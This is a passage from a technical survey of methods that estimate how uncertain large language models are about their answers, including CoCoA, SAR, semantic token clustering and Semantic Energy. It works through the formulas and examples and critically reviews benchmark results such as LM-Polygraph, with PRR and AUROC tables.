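CoCoA, the method that Vashurin and colleagues propose, scores the answer the user receives, $\mathbf{s}^*$. It needs that answer's token probabilities and $M$ other sampled answers. A similarity model, trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, compares the answer with each sample and returns a number $f$ between 0 and 1. The score multiplies the model's own uncertainty about the answer, $u$, by the average disagreement:

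$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(\mathbf{s}^*\mid x)=u(\mathbf{s}^*\mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[1-f(\mathbf{s}^*,\mathbf{s}^{(m)})\right]$$

For $u$, a developer can use the negative log-probability of the answer, its perplexity or its mean token entropy.

Suppose a model gives its answers to two questions a probability of 0.5 each, so that $u=-\ln 0.5=0.69$ for both. On the first question, the samples reword the answer, and the average disagreement is 0.05. On the second, half the samples contradict the answer, and the average is 0.5. CoCoA gives scores of 0.03 and 0.35, while sequence probability alone would score both answers the same. If the disagreement is instead 0.05 on both questions, the token probabilities can still separate the answers. Answers with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 then score 0.0005 and 0.005.

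CoCoA's uncertainty score is a product, so it is small whenever either factor is small, and CoCoA accepts a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. If the similarity model returns exactly 1 for every sample, the score is zero whatever the token probabilities. For high-risk uses, *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) suggests taking the larger of the two factors instead, which would reject more answers.

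Vashurin and colleagues present the score as an expected loss, in the same decision-theoretic framework as Wang and Holmes. But they define the loss as a product from the start, so the framework doesn't explain why the factors should be multiplied rather than added. They justify multiplying empirically, since adding the factors predicted quality less well. This may be because a negative log-probability has no upper limit while the disagreement can't exceed 1, so the probability can dominate a plain sum. They also got better results from comparing the samples with the answer shown than from averaging over all pairs of samples. This supports Lin and colleagues' view that a score for a particular answer should be about that answer.

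The tests used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B, with greedy answers. The figures here are average PRRs over the three models, counting only the first half of the answers discarded:

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.272 |
| Disagreement with samples | 0.467 | 0.410 | 0.100 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.406 | 0.339 | 0.068 |
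| CoCoA, using sequence probability | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.322 |

The evidence that the two factors complement each other is strongest in translation, where their product scores about 0.10 higher than the better factor alone. In question answering, the product scores only 0.02 higher than disagreement alone.

Hobelsberger and colleagues independently tested CoCoA on an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, using ten samples. CoCoA's AUROC was slightly higher than sequence probability's on yes/no questions (0.687 against 0.673) and on questions about a passage (0.844 against 0.836), the same on TriviaQA (0.841), and clearly lower on elementary maths problems (0.786 against 0.838). Its average over the four datasets was 0.79, compared with 0.80 for sequence probability, though the researchers conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall. CoCoA had lower calibration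 error on three of the four datasets. Neither score is a probability of being right, so the researchers rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, and the calibration errors depend partly on how they did this.

Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that a general-purpose similarity model can miss the small differences that matter in precise reasoning, which fits the loss on maths. For example, the model may score two solutions that end in 42 and 43 as almost identical.

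### SAR: weighting tokens and samples by relevance

CoCoA still gives every token of the answer equal weight. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, try to give more weight to the words that carry the meaning. Their method, SAR, uses several sampled answers, the token probabilities of those answers and a similarity model.

To find the relevance of a token, the program deletes it and measures how much the meaning changes. If $\mathbf{s}_{-i}$ is the answer without its $i$-th token, the relevance and the resulting score, TokenSAR, are

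$$R_i=1-f(x\mathbf{s},\,x\mathbf{s}_{-i}),\qquad \text{TokenSAR}(\mathbf{s})=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i}{\sum_n R_n}\ln p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

The similarity model sees the question $x$ together with the answer both times. Because the weights sum to 1, the score is a weighted version of length normalisation. This is the calculation for the earlier sentence about Paris, with invented relevances:

| Token | Probability | $-\ln p$ | Relevance | Weight | Contribution |
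|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0241 |
| capital | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.0084 |
| of | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| France | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Paris | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.0390 |

The contributions sum to 0.073, which gives a probability of 0.93, compared with 0.79 under ordinary length normalisation. The share of the total from "The" falls from 85% to 33%, while the share from "Paris" rises from less than 4% to 53%.

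The weighting doesn't give different wordings of an answer similar scores, though. The one-word answer "Paris" has a single token, which gets all the weight, so its score is $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51. Ordinary length normalisation also gives "Paris" 0.51 but gives the sentence 0.24, so the weighting widens the gap between them. The model's uncertainty about how to begin its reply lowers the probability of the first token. The weighting can discount that token when it is "The" in the sentence, but not when it is "Paris", the only token in the short answer.

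SAR addresses differences in wording by also comparing the samples. It raises the probability of each sample according to how similar the others are:

$$E_j=-\ln\Bigl[p(\mathbf{s}^{(j)}\mid x)+\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k\neq j}f(\mathbf{s}^{(j)},\mathbf{s}^{(k)})\,p(\mathbf{s}^{(k)}\mid x)\Bigr]$$

SentSAR is the average of $E_j$ over the samples. For example, if the samples are "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, and if $t=1$ and similarity is 1 between the two Paris answers and 0 otherwise, then $E_j$ is $-\ln 0.9$ for each Paris answer and $-\ln 0.1$ for "London". Semantic entropy also assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two meanings, but SentSAR doesn't require grouping the answers. Duan and colleagues prefer graded similarity because they judged about 37% of an inference model's entailment decisions to be wrong on 120 questions with long answers.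 They set $t$ to 0.001 in their experiments, which multiplies the support from other samples by a thousand, but setting it to 1 changed the AUROC by no more than 0.002.

The full SAR score uses the same formula with each answer's probability replaced by $e^{-\text{TokenSAR}}$. On TriviaQA and a set of science questions, with four instruction-tuned models and five samples, the average AUROCs were:

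| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sequence entropy | 0.675 |
| Length-normalised sequence entropy | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 |
| TokenSAR | 0.678 |
| SentSAR | 0.727 |
| SAR | 0.724 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from comparing the samples. Token weighting scored higher than ordinary length normalisation, but barely higher than plain sequence entropy, and adding it to SentSAR brought no improvement. It was more useful on the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, where TokenSAR and SentSAR each had an AUROC of 0.723 on CoQA and combining them raised it to 0.748.

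Comparing the samples takes time. With five samples from a 13-billion-parameter model, SentSAR took 7.9 seconds per question, semantic entropy 6.8 and sequence entropy 5.3. With only two samples, SentSAR took 2.6 seconds and still had a higher AUROC than the other two methods had with five.

Other researchers' results are less favourable to the token weighting. In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested TokenSAR on six models and three sets of factual questions. It did worse than perplexity in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and tied in the other. They prompted the models for short answers, which contain little filler to discount. With all six models, the full SAR score beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA but lost to it on NQ, a set of Google queries.

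### Adding up similar tokens in one answer

Cao and colleagues use semantic token clustering. At each position in an answer, the method adds the probabilities of alternative tokens that would have meant the same thing, rather than reweighting the answer's tokens, so it needs only one generated answer.

A language model stores an embedding for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. In a preparation step done once per model, a standard clustering algorithm sorts the vocabulary into 16,000 groups, one of which contains "TV", "television" and their variants. The groups exclude function words and numerals. Numerals are excluded because two with similar embeddings can have different values.

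When the model answers a question, the program collects a set $T_i$ of matching tokens at each position. The set contains every token in the same group as the chosen one, along with every token that could begin the rest of the answer, such as "tele" if the answer continues with "television". The score is

$$U_{\text{STC}}(\mathbf{s}\mid x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v\in T_i}p(v\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Suppose a model gives the answer "television" a probability of 0.45, "TV" 0.30 and "tele" 0.10. Because the three answers mean the same thing, their probabilities are added to give 0.85, so the uncertainty is 0.15 instead of 0.55.

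Compared with the plain probability of the same answer, the method raised the average AUROC over six models from 0.753 to 0.794 on NQ, from 0.873 to 0.889 on TriviaQA and from 0.718 to 0.745 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. It also beat semantic entropy with five samples in every combination of model and dataset. It added 0.5% to 7% to the computing time needed to answer, compared with roughly 190% to 480% for semantic entropy. Claim-conditioned probability, which also uses a single answer, came close in AUROC but took far longer because it runs an inference model.

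These gains are easier to interpret than most, because the comparison with plain probability changes only which tokens are counted. But the method merges only alternatives at the same position. In the Paris example, it would not add the 0.3 probability of "The" to that of "Paris", even though the answer that starts with "The" means the same thing. This weakness is hard to see when answers are short. The method also groups tokens without considering context, so a word with two meanings may bring in unrelated tokens. Cao and colleagues expect this to do limited harm because a model usually gives such tokens very low probabilities.

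### Semantic Energy: logits inside clusters

Semantic entropy is always zero when the samples form a single group. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the groups but replaces the probabilities with logits, the raw numbers that the softmax converts into probabilities.

The conversion discards the overall level of the logits. Two tokens with logits of 10 and 8 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with logits of 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that the level matters because earlier work on other models found higher logits for inputs that resemble the training data. If $z(s_i)$ is the logit of the chosen token, the score of a group $C$ is

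$$U(C)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\mathbf{s}\in C}\frac{1}{N_{\mathbf{s}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\mathbf{s}}}z(s_i)$$

where $N_{\mathbf{s}}$ is the number of tokens in answer $\mathbf{s}$. Lower values mean more confidence. If all five samples share a meaning and their average logit is 20, the score is −20. With an average logit of 15 it is −15, though semantic entropy is zero both times. If only three of the five belong to the group, an average logit of 20 gives −12. The score therefore reflects both the size of the group and the level of its logits.

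Ma and colleagues tested Semantic Energy with Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and a Chinese set of factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy in all four combinations of model and dataset. On questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning, Semantic Energy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. Semantic entropy gives all these questions the same value, so its AUROC was 0.50. Such questions are common enough to matter, and when Qwen's samples all agreed on a Chinese question, the shared answer was wrong about 44% of the time.

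The experiment doesn't show that logits measure confidence better than probabilities do. Semantic entropy was the only baseline in the main comparisons, and almost any informative number would break its ties. The obvious baseline to add is the sequence probability of the repeated answer, which comes from the same computation. The theoretical case is also weak. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged, so training doesn't directly tie the level of the logits to what the model has learned. Ma and colleagues concede that logits behave like a measure of confidence only as a side effect of how developers initialise and regularise the network.

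### Predicting disagreement without sampling

Sampling accounts for most of the computation in SentSAR, CoCoA and Semantic Energy. A developer can avoid sampling when the model is in use by training a small model to predict the result that sampling would have given.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* predicts semantic entropy from a model's hidden states. The researchers sample answers to a set of training questions, group them by meaning, and label each question as having high or low semantic entropy. They then train a logistic regression on the hidden states to estimate the probability that semantic entropy is high. Training requires no graded answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples. The researchers also tried hidden states from just before the model begins to answer, which would give a warning in advance.

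A probe trained this way has the same faults as its target, so even one that predicted the target perfectly would fail to flag a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

Vashurin and colleagues use a similar shortcut in CoCoA Light, but keep the token probabilities. A small neural network reads hidden states from the middle of the model and predicts the average disagreement, which is multiplied by the uncertainty of the answer as before. On question answering, replacing the sampled disagreement with the predicted one lowered the average PRR only from 0.490 to 0.481. Without the token probabilities, the predicted disagreement did much worse than the sampled one, at 0.420 against 0.467, so the token probabilities made up for most of the loss. On translation, the predicted disagreement alone did better than the sampled one, at 0.440 against 0.410. A handful of samples gives a noisy estimate,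 and a network trained on many questions may smooth out some of the noise.

### Offering the meanings as options

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) groups sampled answers by meaning and asks the model a multiple-choice question with one option for each group. It uses the probability of each option as the model's confidence in that meaning.

This removes the problem of wording from the final step. If the options are "A. Paris" and "B. Lyon", the model can express its choice in a single letter, and no probability goes to other phrasings. The method resembles the version of P(True) that shows the model its own samples, but here the model chooses among the options directly. If all the samples share a meaning, there is only one option, and its probability gives little information unless the prompt adds an alternative such as "none of these". The paper reports better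 results than its baselines across several models and datasets, and competitive results with only two extra samples.

### What each method needs

| Method | Extra answers per question | Second model | Access to the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoA | Several | Similarity model | Token probabilities |
| CoCoA Light | None after training | Small trained network | Token probabilities and hidden states |
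| SAR | Two to ten | Similarity model | Token probabilities |
| Semantic token clustering | None | None | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary, and embeddings |
| Semantic Energy | Several | Usually, to group answers | Logits |
| Semantic entropy probes | None after training | Logistic regression | Hidden states |
| Clustered self-assessment | Two or more | Usually, to group answers | Probabilities of the options |

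The methods that avoid generating extra answers need the most access to the model. Embeddings and hidden states are available for open models but rarely for commercial ones. Semantic Energy is also hard to use with a commercial model, because the level of the logits can't be recovered from the probabilities the provider returns. A developer who has only the probabilities of the chosen tokens can still run CoCoA or SAR, but must generate several answers per question.

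The gains reported for semantic token clustering, Semantic Energy, CoCoA Light and clustered self-assessment come from the papers that introduced them, as does the evidence for semantic entropy probes. Other researchers have tested CoCoA and SAR, and both did less well than in their own papers. In Vashurin and colleagues' question-answering tests, for instance, SAR's average PRR was 0.452, no better than the 0.453 of plain sequence probability. Duan and colleagues had not used plain sequence probability as a baseline when they introduced SAR.

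## Large comparisons and the effect of answer length

Researchers who introduce a score also choose which rival scores to compare it with and how to run them, and these choices can favour the new score. A benchmark that runs many scores on the same outputs reduces this problem. The LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues is especially useful here because its tasks range from one-letter answers to worked maths solutions.

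### The tasks and scores in LM-Polygraph

Vashurin and colleagues ran two base models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, on seven datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Average reference length (tokens) | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 3 | Accuracy |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 4 | AlignScore |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 4 | AlignScore |
| XSum | Summaries | 30 | ROUGE-L, AlignScore |
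| WMT14 | French–English translation | 33 | COMET, AlignScore |
| WMT19 | German–English translation | 34 | COMET, AlignScore |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 129 | Accuracy |

AlignScore uses a language model to judge how well an output agrees with a reference answer. COMET is a trained measure of translation quality, and ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording. Most datasets contributed up to 2,000 test items. The prompts included five worked examples for MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K, but none for translation or summarisation.

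The benchmark's version of semantic entropy differs from both the 2023 and the 2024 estimators. It weights each group by its share of the $M$ samples but does not rescale the string probabilities:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}(x)=-\sum_{c}\frac{M_c}{M}\ln\sum_{\mathbf{s}\in c}p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)$$

If all the samples share a meaning, the formula gives the negative logarithm of their total probability instead of zero, so it can still rank questions on which the samples agree. If every sample has a different meaning, it reduces to ordinary sequence entropy. The difference between the two scores in this benchmark therefore measures fairly directly what grouping by meaning adds.

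The benchmark also includes several scores from Lin and colleagues that need only the text of the samples. One of them, the degree matrix, averages the similarity $f$ over all pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself, and subtracts the result from 1:

$$U_{\text{Deg}}(x)=1-\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}f(\mathbf{s}^{(i)},\mathbf{s}^{(j)})$$

When every similarity is 0 or 1, this score is the chance that two samples picked at random, with replacement, differ in meaning. If nine of ten samples agree and the tenth differs from all of them, the similarities sum to 81 + 1 = 82 over the 100 ordered pairs, and the score is 0.18. An even split between two meanings gives 0.5. In the version discussed below, the similarity is the probability of entailment from an inference model, averaged over both directions.

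### Results by task

These are the PRRs for Stable LM and then Mistral, counting only the first half of the outputs discarded:

| Task and measure | Sequence probability | Sequence entropy | Semantic entropy | SAR | Degree matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.17, 0.35 | 0.22, 0.39 | 0.33, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.41 |
| CoQA | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.24, 0.26 | 0.26, 0.29 | 0.33, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.35 |
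| TriviaQA | 0.56, 0.63 | 0.46, 0.52 | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.59, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.35, 0.47 | 0.37, 0.49 | 0.40, 0.48 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.34 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | −0.24, 0.06 | 0.17, 0.18 | 0.17, 0.18 | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.04, 0.13 |
| XSum, AlignScore | −0.09, 0.06 | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.30, 0.28 | 0.20, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| WMT14, COMET | 0.34, 0.31 | 0.34, 0.27 | 0.35, 0.27 | 0.44, 0.34 | 0.29, 0.22 |
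| WMT14, AlignScore | 0.09, 0.08 | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.13 | 0.21, 0.22 |
| WMT19, COMET | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.43, 0.36 | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.41, 0.34 |
| WMT19, AlignScore | 0.11, 0.12 | 0.08, 0.11 | 0.13, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.18 | 0.31, 0.29 |

On the three datasets with short answers, sequence probability beat semantic entropy with both models. The gap was largest on MMLU, where the model only has to name an option. Vashurin and colleagues point out that such short, constrained answers give sampling-based methods little diversity to use. On CoQA and TriviaQA the gap was 0.02 to 0.05, and the degree matrix did better than both methods.

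Semantic entropy beat sequence entropy on all three short-answer datasets, by 0.06 to 0.07 on TriviaQA and by less on CoQA. This agrees with the studies by Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues. But the plain probability of one answer, which those studies left out, did better than both measures.

Sequence probability failed on summaries, with PRRs between −0.24 and 0.06. Mean token entropy was worse when AlignScore measured quality, at −0.41 for Stable LM and −0.33 for Mistral, so the summaries with the most predictable tokens tended to be the worst. This may be because a base model prompted without examples sometimes falls into repetitive text, which is easy to predict but useless as a summary. The summaries were very poor overall, with an average AlignScore of 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, compared with more than 0.8 for the translations.

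On summaries, semantic entropy and sequence entropy both did much better than sequence probability. With AlignScore, using sequence entropy instead of sequence probability raised the PRR by 0.36 for Stable LM and 0.21 for Mistral. Grouping by meaning then added only 0.03 and 0.01, and with ROUGE-L it added nothing. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from using several samples. Sampled summaries are probably seldom close enough in meaning to share a group, and when none do, semantic entropy equals sequence entropy.

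The translation results depend on how quality is measured. With COMET, sequence probability did better than semantic entropy in three of four combinations of model and dataset, but with AlignScore it did worse in all four, by at most 0.03. The degree matrix was the weakest of the five scores with COMET and by far the best with AlignScore.

Some methods outside the table also did well on particular tasks. Claim-conditioned probability, which swaps in alternative tokens and checks whether the meaning changes, matched sequence probability on average over the question-answering datasets. It had the highest PRR for Mistral on both MMLU (0.48) and GSM8K (0.53). Density-based methods measure how far the model's hidden state lies from those of training examples. They mostly did poorly when used alone, with PRRs below zero on TriviaQA. A hybrid that combines such a distance with a token-probability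 score had the highest PRR for Stable LM on GSM8K (0.50).

### Results by length

Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the outputs from both models and all tasks by length into seven ranges, with about the same number of outputs in each. They measured quality with AlignScore throughout.

| Output length (characters) | Sequence probability | Sequence entropy | Semantic entropy | SAR | Degree matrix |
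|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Sequence probability scores 0.17 higher than semantic entropy on answers of 3 to 6 characters and 0.30 lower on answers of 139 to 210. The two score the same at about 25 characters, roughly where a short phrase becomes a sentence. Based on this evidence, Vashurin and colleagues recommend sampling methods for longer outputs and token-probability scores for short answers, where these scores often match the sampling methods with much less computation. They consider SAR the most robust choice across lengths.

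The table is weaker evidence than it seems that length decides which score works better, because the length ranges also partly separate the answers by task. The shortest range must consist largely of MMLU's option letters, the next two of answers to CoQA and TriviaQA, and the longest of maths solutions. Summaries and translations have similar lengths and share the ranges in between.

A score can have a high PRR on a mix of summaries and translations even if it can't rank the outputs within either task. Suppose a range contains equal numbers of summaries, with an average quality of 0.05, and translations, with an average of 0.84. Suppose also that a score gives every summary a higher uncertainty than every translation, but is otherwise random. Discarding the most uncertain half of the outputs would remove all the summaries and raise the average quality of the rest from about 0.45 to 0.84.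 The score's PRR would be high, but it wouldn't help a developer who runs only a translation system, because it can't tell good translations from bad ones.

The published figures suggest that this happened. For answers of 86 to 210 characters, the degree matrix has a PRR of 0.77 to 0.78. Within single tasks, with the same measure of quality, it reached only 0.30 on summaries and 0.21 to 0.31 on translations. Semantic entropy has a PRR of 0.68 to 0.72 in the same length ranges, but only about 0.29 on summaries and 0.10 to 0.15 on translations. The scores in the middle rows are probably due in large part to sampled summaries varying more than sampled translations.

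Comparing the scores within each task shows a weaker link with length. Maths solutions are about thirty times as long as trivia answers, yet semantic entropy led sequence probability on GSM8K by only 0.05 with Stable LM and 0.01 with Mistral. Semantic entropy had no consistent lead on translations, which are about eight times as long as trivia answers. Its lead was similar to the one in the length table only on summaries. The benchmark therefore supports choosing a score by task, but it doesn't show that length alone causes the difference.

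### Agreement in wording or in meaning

The benchmark also has versions of the degree matrix that differ only in how they measure similarity. One uses the share of words that two samples have in common, and the other uses entailment. Across the ranges in the length table, using entailment instead of word overlap made no difference to the PRR at 1 to 2 characters, added 0.03 to 0.04 up to 24 characters, and added 0.07 to 0.10 beyond that. Comparing meanings therefore helps, and helps more as outputs get longer, but word overlap alone gives most of the PRR. At 139 to 210 characters, the word-overlap version had a PRR of 0.68, the same as semantic entropy.

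Lexical similarity did at least as well as semantic entropy in all seven length ranges and in all eight combinations of model and question-answering dataset. It measures the average overlap in wording between samples, here using ROUGE-L, which looks for shared sequences of words. This result doesn't refute the argument for measuring confidence over meanings, because two answers that share a meaning often share words, and a score that allows partial matches can avoid some of the errors of strict grouping. But a count of shared words that takes less computation does as well, so semantic entropy's results can't be credited to its treatment of meaning.

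Results on instruction-tuned models point the same way. For these tests, Vashurin and colleagues treated the models as services that return only text, so they used discrete semantic entropy and could not compute sequence probability. As a substitute, they took the share of samples that were identical to the most common one. These are average PRRs over CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU:

| Score | GPT-4o mini | Stable LM 2 12B Chat | Mistral 7B Instruct |
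|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous count of meanings | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Share of the most common string | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Best form of verbalised confidence | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| P(True), from repeated queries | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

On GPT-4o mini, discrete semantic entropy and the share of the most common string had the same PRR, to two decimal places, on each of the three datasets. On the other models, the PRR of semantic entropy was at most 0.03 higher. With answers this short, counting identical strings detects nearly all of the disagreement that counting meanings detects.

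### Asking the model how sure it is

P(True) was close to useless on the two base models. Its PRR was between −0.29 and 0.13 on MMLU, CoQA and TriviaQA, and on GSM8K it was 0.29 with Stable LM but zero with Mistral. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the models were too small to judge their own answers, since the original work on P(True) found this ability in larger models. The version for models that return only text repeats the question of whether the answer is true and counts how often the model replies "True". It worked better on TriviaQA, with PRRs of 0.19 to 0.40, but its PRR on CoQA was still about zero.

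The benchmark includes several ways to obtain verbalised confidence. A model can give a number along with its answer or in a second reply, for one guess or for several, and with or without reasoning first. It can also choose a phrase such as "very likely", which the researchers convert to a number. No form worked best in every case. Asking for reasoning first and a number afterwards gave GPT-4o mini an average PRR of 0.40, nearly as good as the best sampling method, but gave Stable LM only 0.13.

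Verbalised confidence did best on MMLU. For GPT-4o mini, asking about several guesses in a second reply scored 0.44, compared with 0.32 for the continuous count of meanings. For Mistral Instruct, the best verbalised score was 0.34, compared with 0.27. On CoQA and TriviaQA, the best sampling score beat verbalised confidence with all three models. A model can consistently choose the same answer letter while being unsure of the subject, and asking it directly may reveal some of that doubt. The "best" figures slightly overstate how well verbalised confidence performs, because each is the highest of six forms, selected after seeing the results.

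### A newer comparison on Qwen and Llama

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores on two small Qwen3 models, two small Llama 3.2 models and DeepSeek-V3. They used the datasets TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval (164 programming problems). The models gave only an answer in one condition and wrote out their reasoning first in the other.

The researchers' overall ranking averages seven measures. For direct answers, it puts the degree matrix and the continuous count of meanings first and sequence probability second. The average is hard to interpret as a test of error detection because three of the measures concern calibration. These are expected calibration error, the largest calibration error in any bin, and the Brier score. For entropies and similarity scores, all three depend on how the researchers rescaled the scores.

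Two of the other measures are nearly equivalent. One is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the most uncertain are dropped, and the other is their average error rate, which the paper labels "coverage". For sequence probability on TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B, they are 59.91% and 40.08%, which sum to almost exactly 100%, as they do for other scores. The ranking therefore counts this result twice, and the "coverage" column doesn't test the kind of formal guarantee that the word usually implies.

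AUROC is easier to compare with earlier studies. These are the values for direct answers to TriviaQA questions:

| Model | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix | P(True) | Verbalised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.676 | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.650 | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.847 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.858 | 0.731 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 0.769 | 0.814 | 0.523 | 0.604 |
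| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.597 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.487 | 0.518 |

On the same dataset, sequence probability outperformed semantic entropy by 0.09 with Qwen3-4B but underperformed it by 0.22 with Llama-3.2-3B. The reported standard errors are below 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

Judging by the calibration figures, the Llama models may well have given long answers to trivia questions. For sequence probability on Llama-3.2-3B, the expected calibration error and the Brier score are both 0.518, as they would be if about 52% of the answers were right and nearly every answer had a sequence probability close to zero. Probabilities close to 1 with 48% of answers right would give the same two figures, but the length-normalised probabilities would then also be close to 1 and have the same calibration error. Their calibration error is 0.379. The same pattern appears on Llama-3.2-1B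 but not on the Qwen models. Sequence probabilities near zero usually mean long answers.

Hobelsberger and colleagues' results support this reading. Sequence probability reached 0.841 on TriviaQA when they tested a Llama 3.2 model of the same size, so the model family can't be the whole explanation. Differences in prompt or answer format probably matter. Length normalisation did not fix the problem in Ou and colleagues' tests, where it gave 0.628 and 0.606 on the Llama models, little better than the plain product.

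The performance of P(True) also varied by model. It ranked answers better than any other score on Qwen3-4B but slightly worse than guessing on Llama-3.2-3B. Even on Qwen3-4B, its expected calibration error was 0.535, compared with 0.217 for sequence probability, so a developer would have to rescale it before showing it to users.

On GSM8K without reasoning, the models solved only a few percent of the problems, which makes the results imprecise. Sequence probability had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on three of the four models, including 0.610 against 0.511 on Qwen3-4B. Comparisons with P(True) are unreliable because the rows don't seem to describe the same answers. On Qwen3-4B, P(True) and sequence probability had similar AUROCs (0.640 and 0.610), but the average accuracy of the remaining answers was 38% for P(True) and 6% for sequence probability. Two methods with such similar AUROCs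 could not produce averages that far apart if they were ranking the same answers.

### When the model reasons before answering

Written reasoning helped the scores based on agreement more than those based on token probabilities. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Dataset and condition | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, answer only | 0.676 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
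| TriviaQA, with reasoning | 0.692 | 0.806 | 0.844 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 0.473 | 0.459 | 0.457 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 0.708 | 0.742 | 0.884 |

On TriviaQA, sequence probability barely changed, while the degree matrix gained 0.145. Ou and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gives agreement-based methods more to compare. Another possible explanation is that separate chains of reasoning test an answer more thoroughly than separate guesses do, so a wrong answer is less likely to recur. The sequence probability of a long chain also depends on every choice of wording in it.

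Comparing the GSM8K figures with and without reasoning requires more caution, because reasoning raised the model's accuracy from a few percent to about 70%, so the two conditions involve very different sets of errors. Within the reasoning condition, however, all the methods were tested on the same problems. The degree matrix scored 0.14 higher than semantic entropy, a much larger gap than the 0.03 between semantic entropy and sequence probability. BSDetector, which combines agreement among samples with the model's assessment of its own answer, scored highest of all, at 0.927.

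LM-Polygraph reported the opposite result on this dataset, where the degree matrix did worse than sequence probability with both base models. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results. Together, they show that agreement scores are neither always better nor always worse for long maths solutions.

Nearly every method did poorly on programming problems. With direct answers from Qwen3-4B, the AUROC on HumanEval was 0.475 for sequence probability and 0.471 for semantic entropy, both close to chance. Standard errors were about 0.04 to 0.05 because the set is small. Self-assessment with P(True) did better on the Qwen models, scoring 0.703 and 0.636, but not on the Llama models. Reasoning lowered the average results slightly. An inference model trained on ordinary sentences may be a poor judge of agreement in code,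 because two correct programs can look very different and two nearly identical ones can behave differently.

DeepSeek-V3 is the only large model in the study. Ou and colleagues accessed it through a service and did not test sequence probability or semantic entropy on it. On TriviaQA, the degree matrix had an AUROC of 0.573, well below its results on the small models. A plausible reason is that the larger model gives the same answer every time to most trivia questions, so agreement does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, BSDetector reached 0.810, compared with 0.685 for the degree matrix, so self-assessment again added information that agreement lacked.

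### Studies that compare only one side

Some large comparisons cover too few kinds of score to show whether token probabilities or meanings measure confidence better. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* (ICML, 2026) compares single-pass and multi-pass scores on mathematical reasoning. Single-pass scores reuse the probabilities from the original answer. Multi-pass scores require running the model again, either to ask it to verify its answer or to apply Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to see how much its probabilities change.

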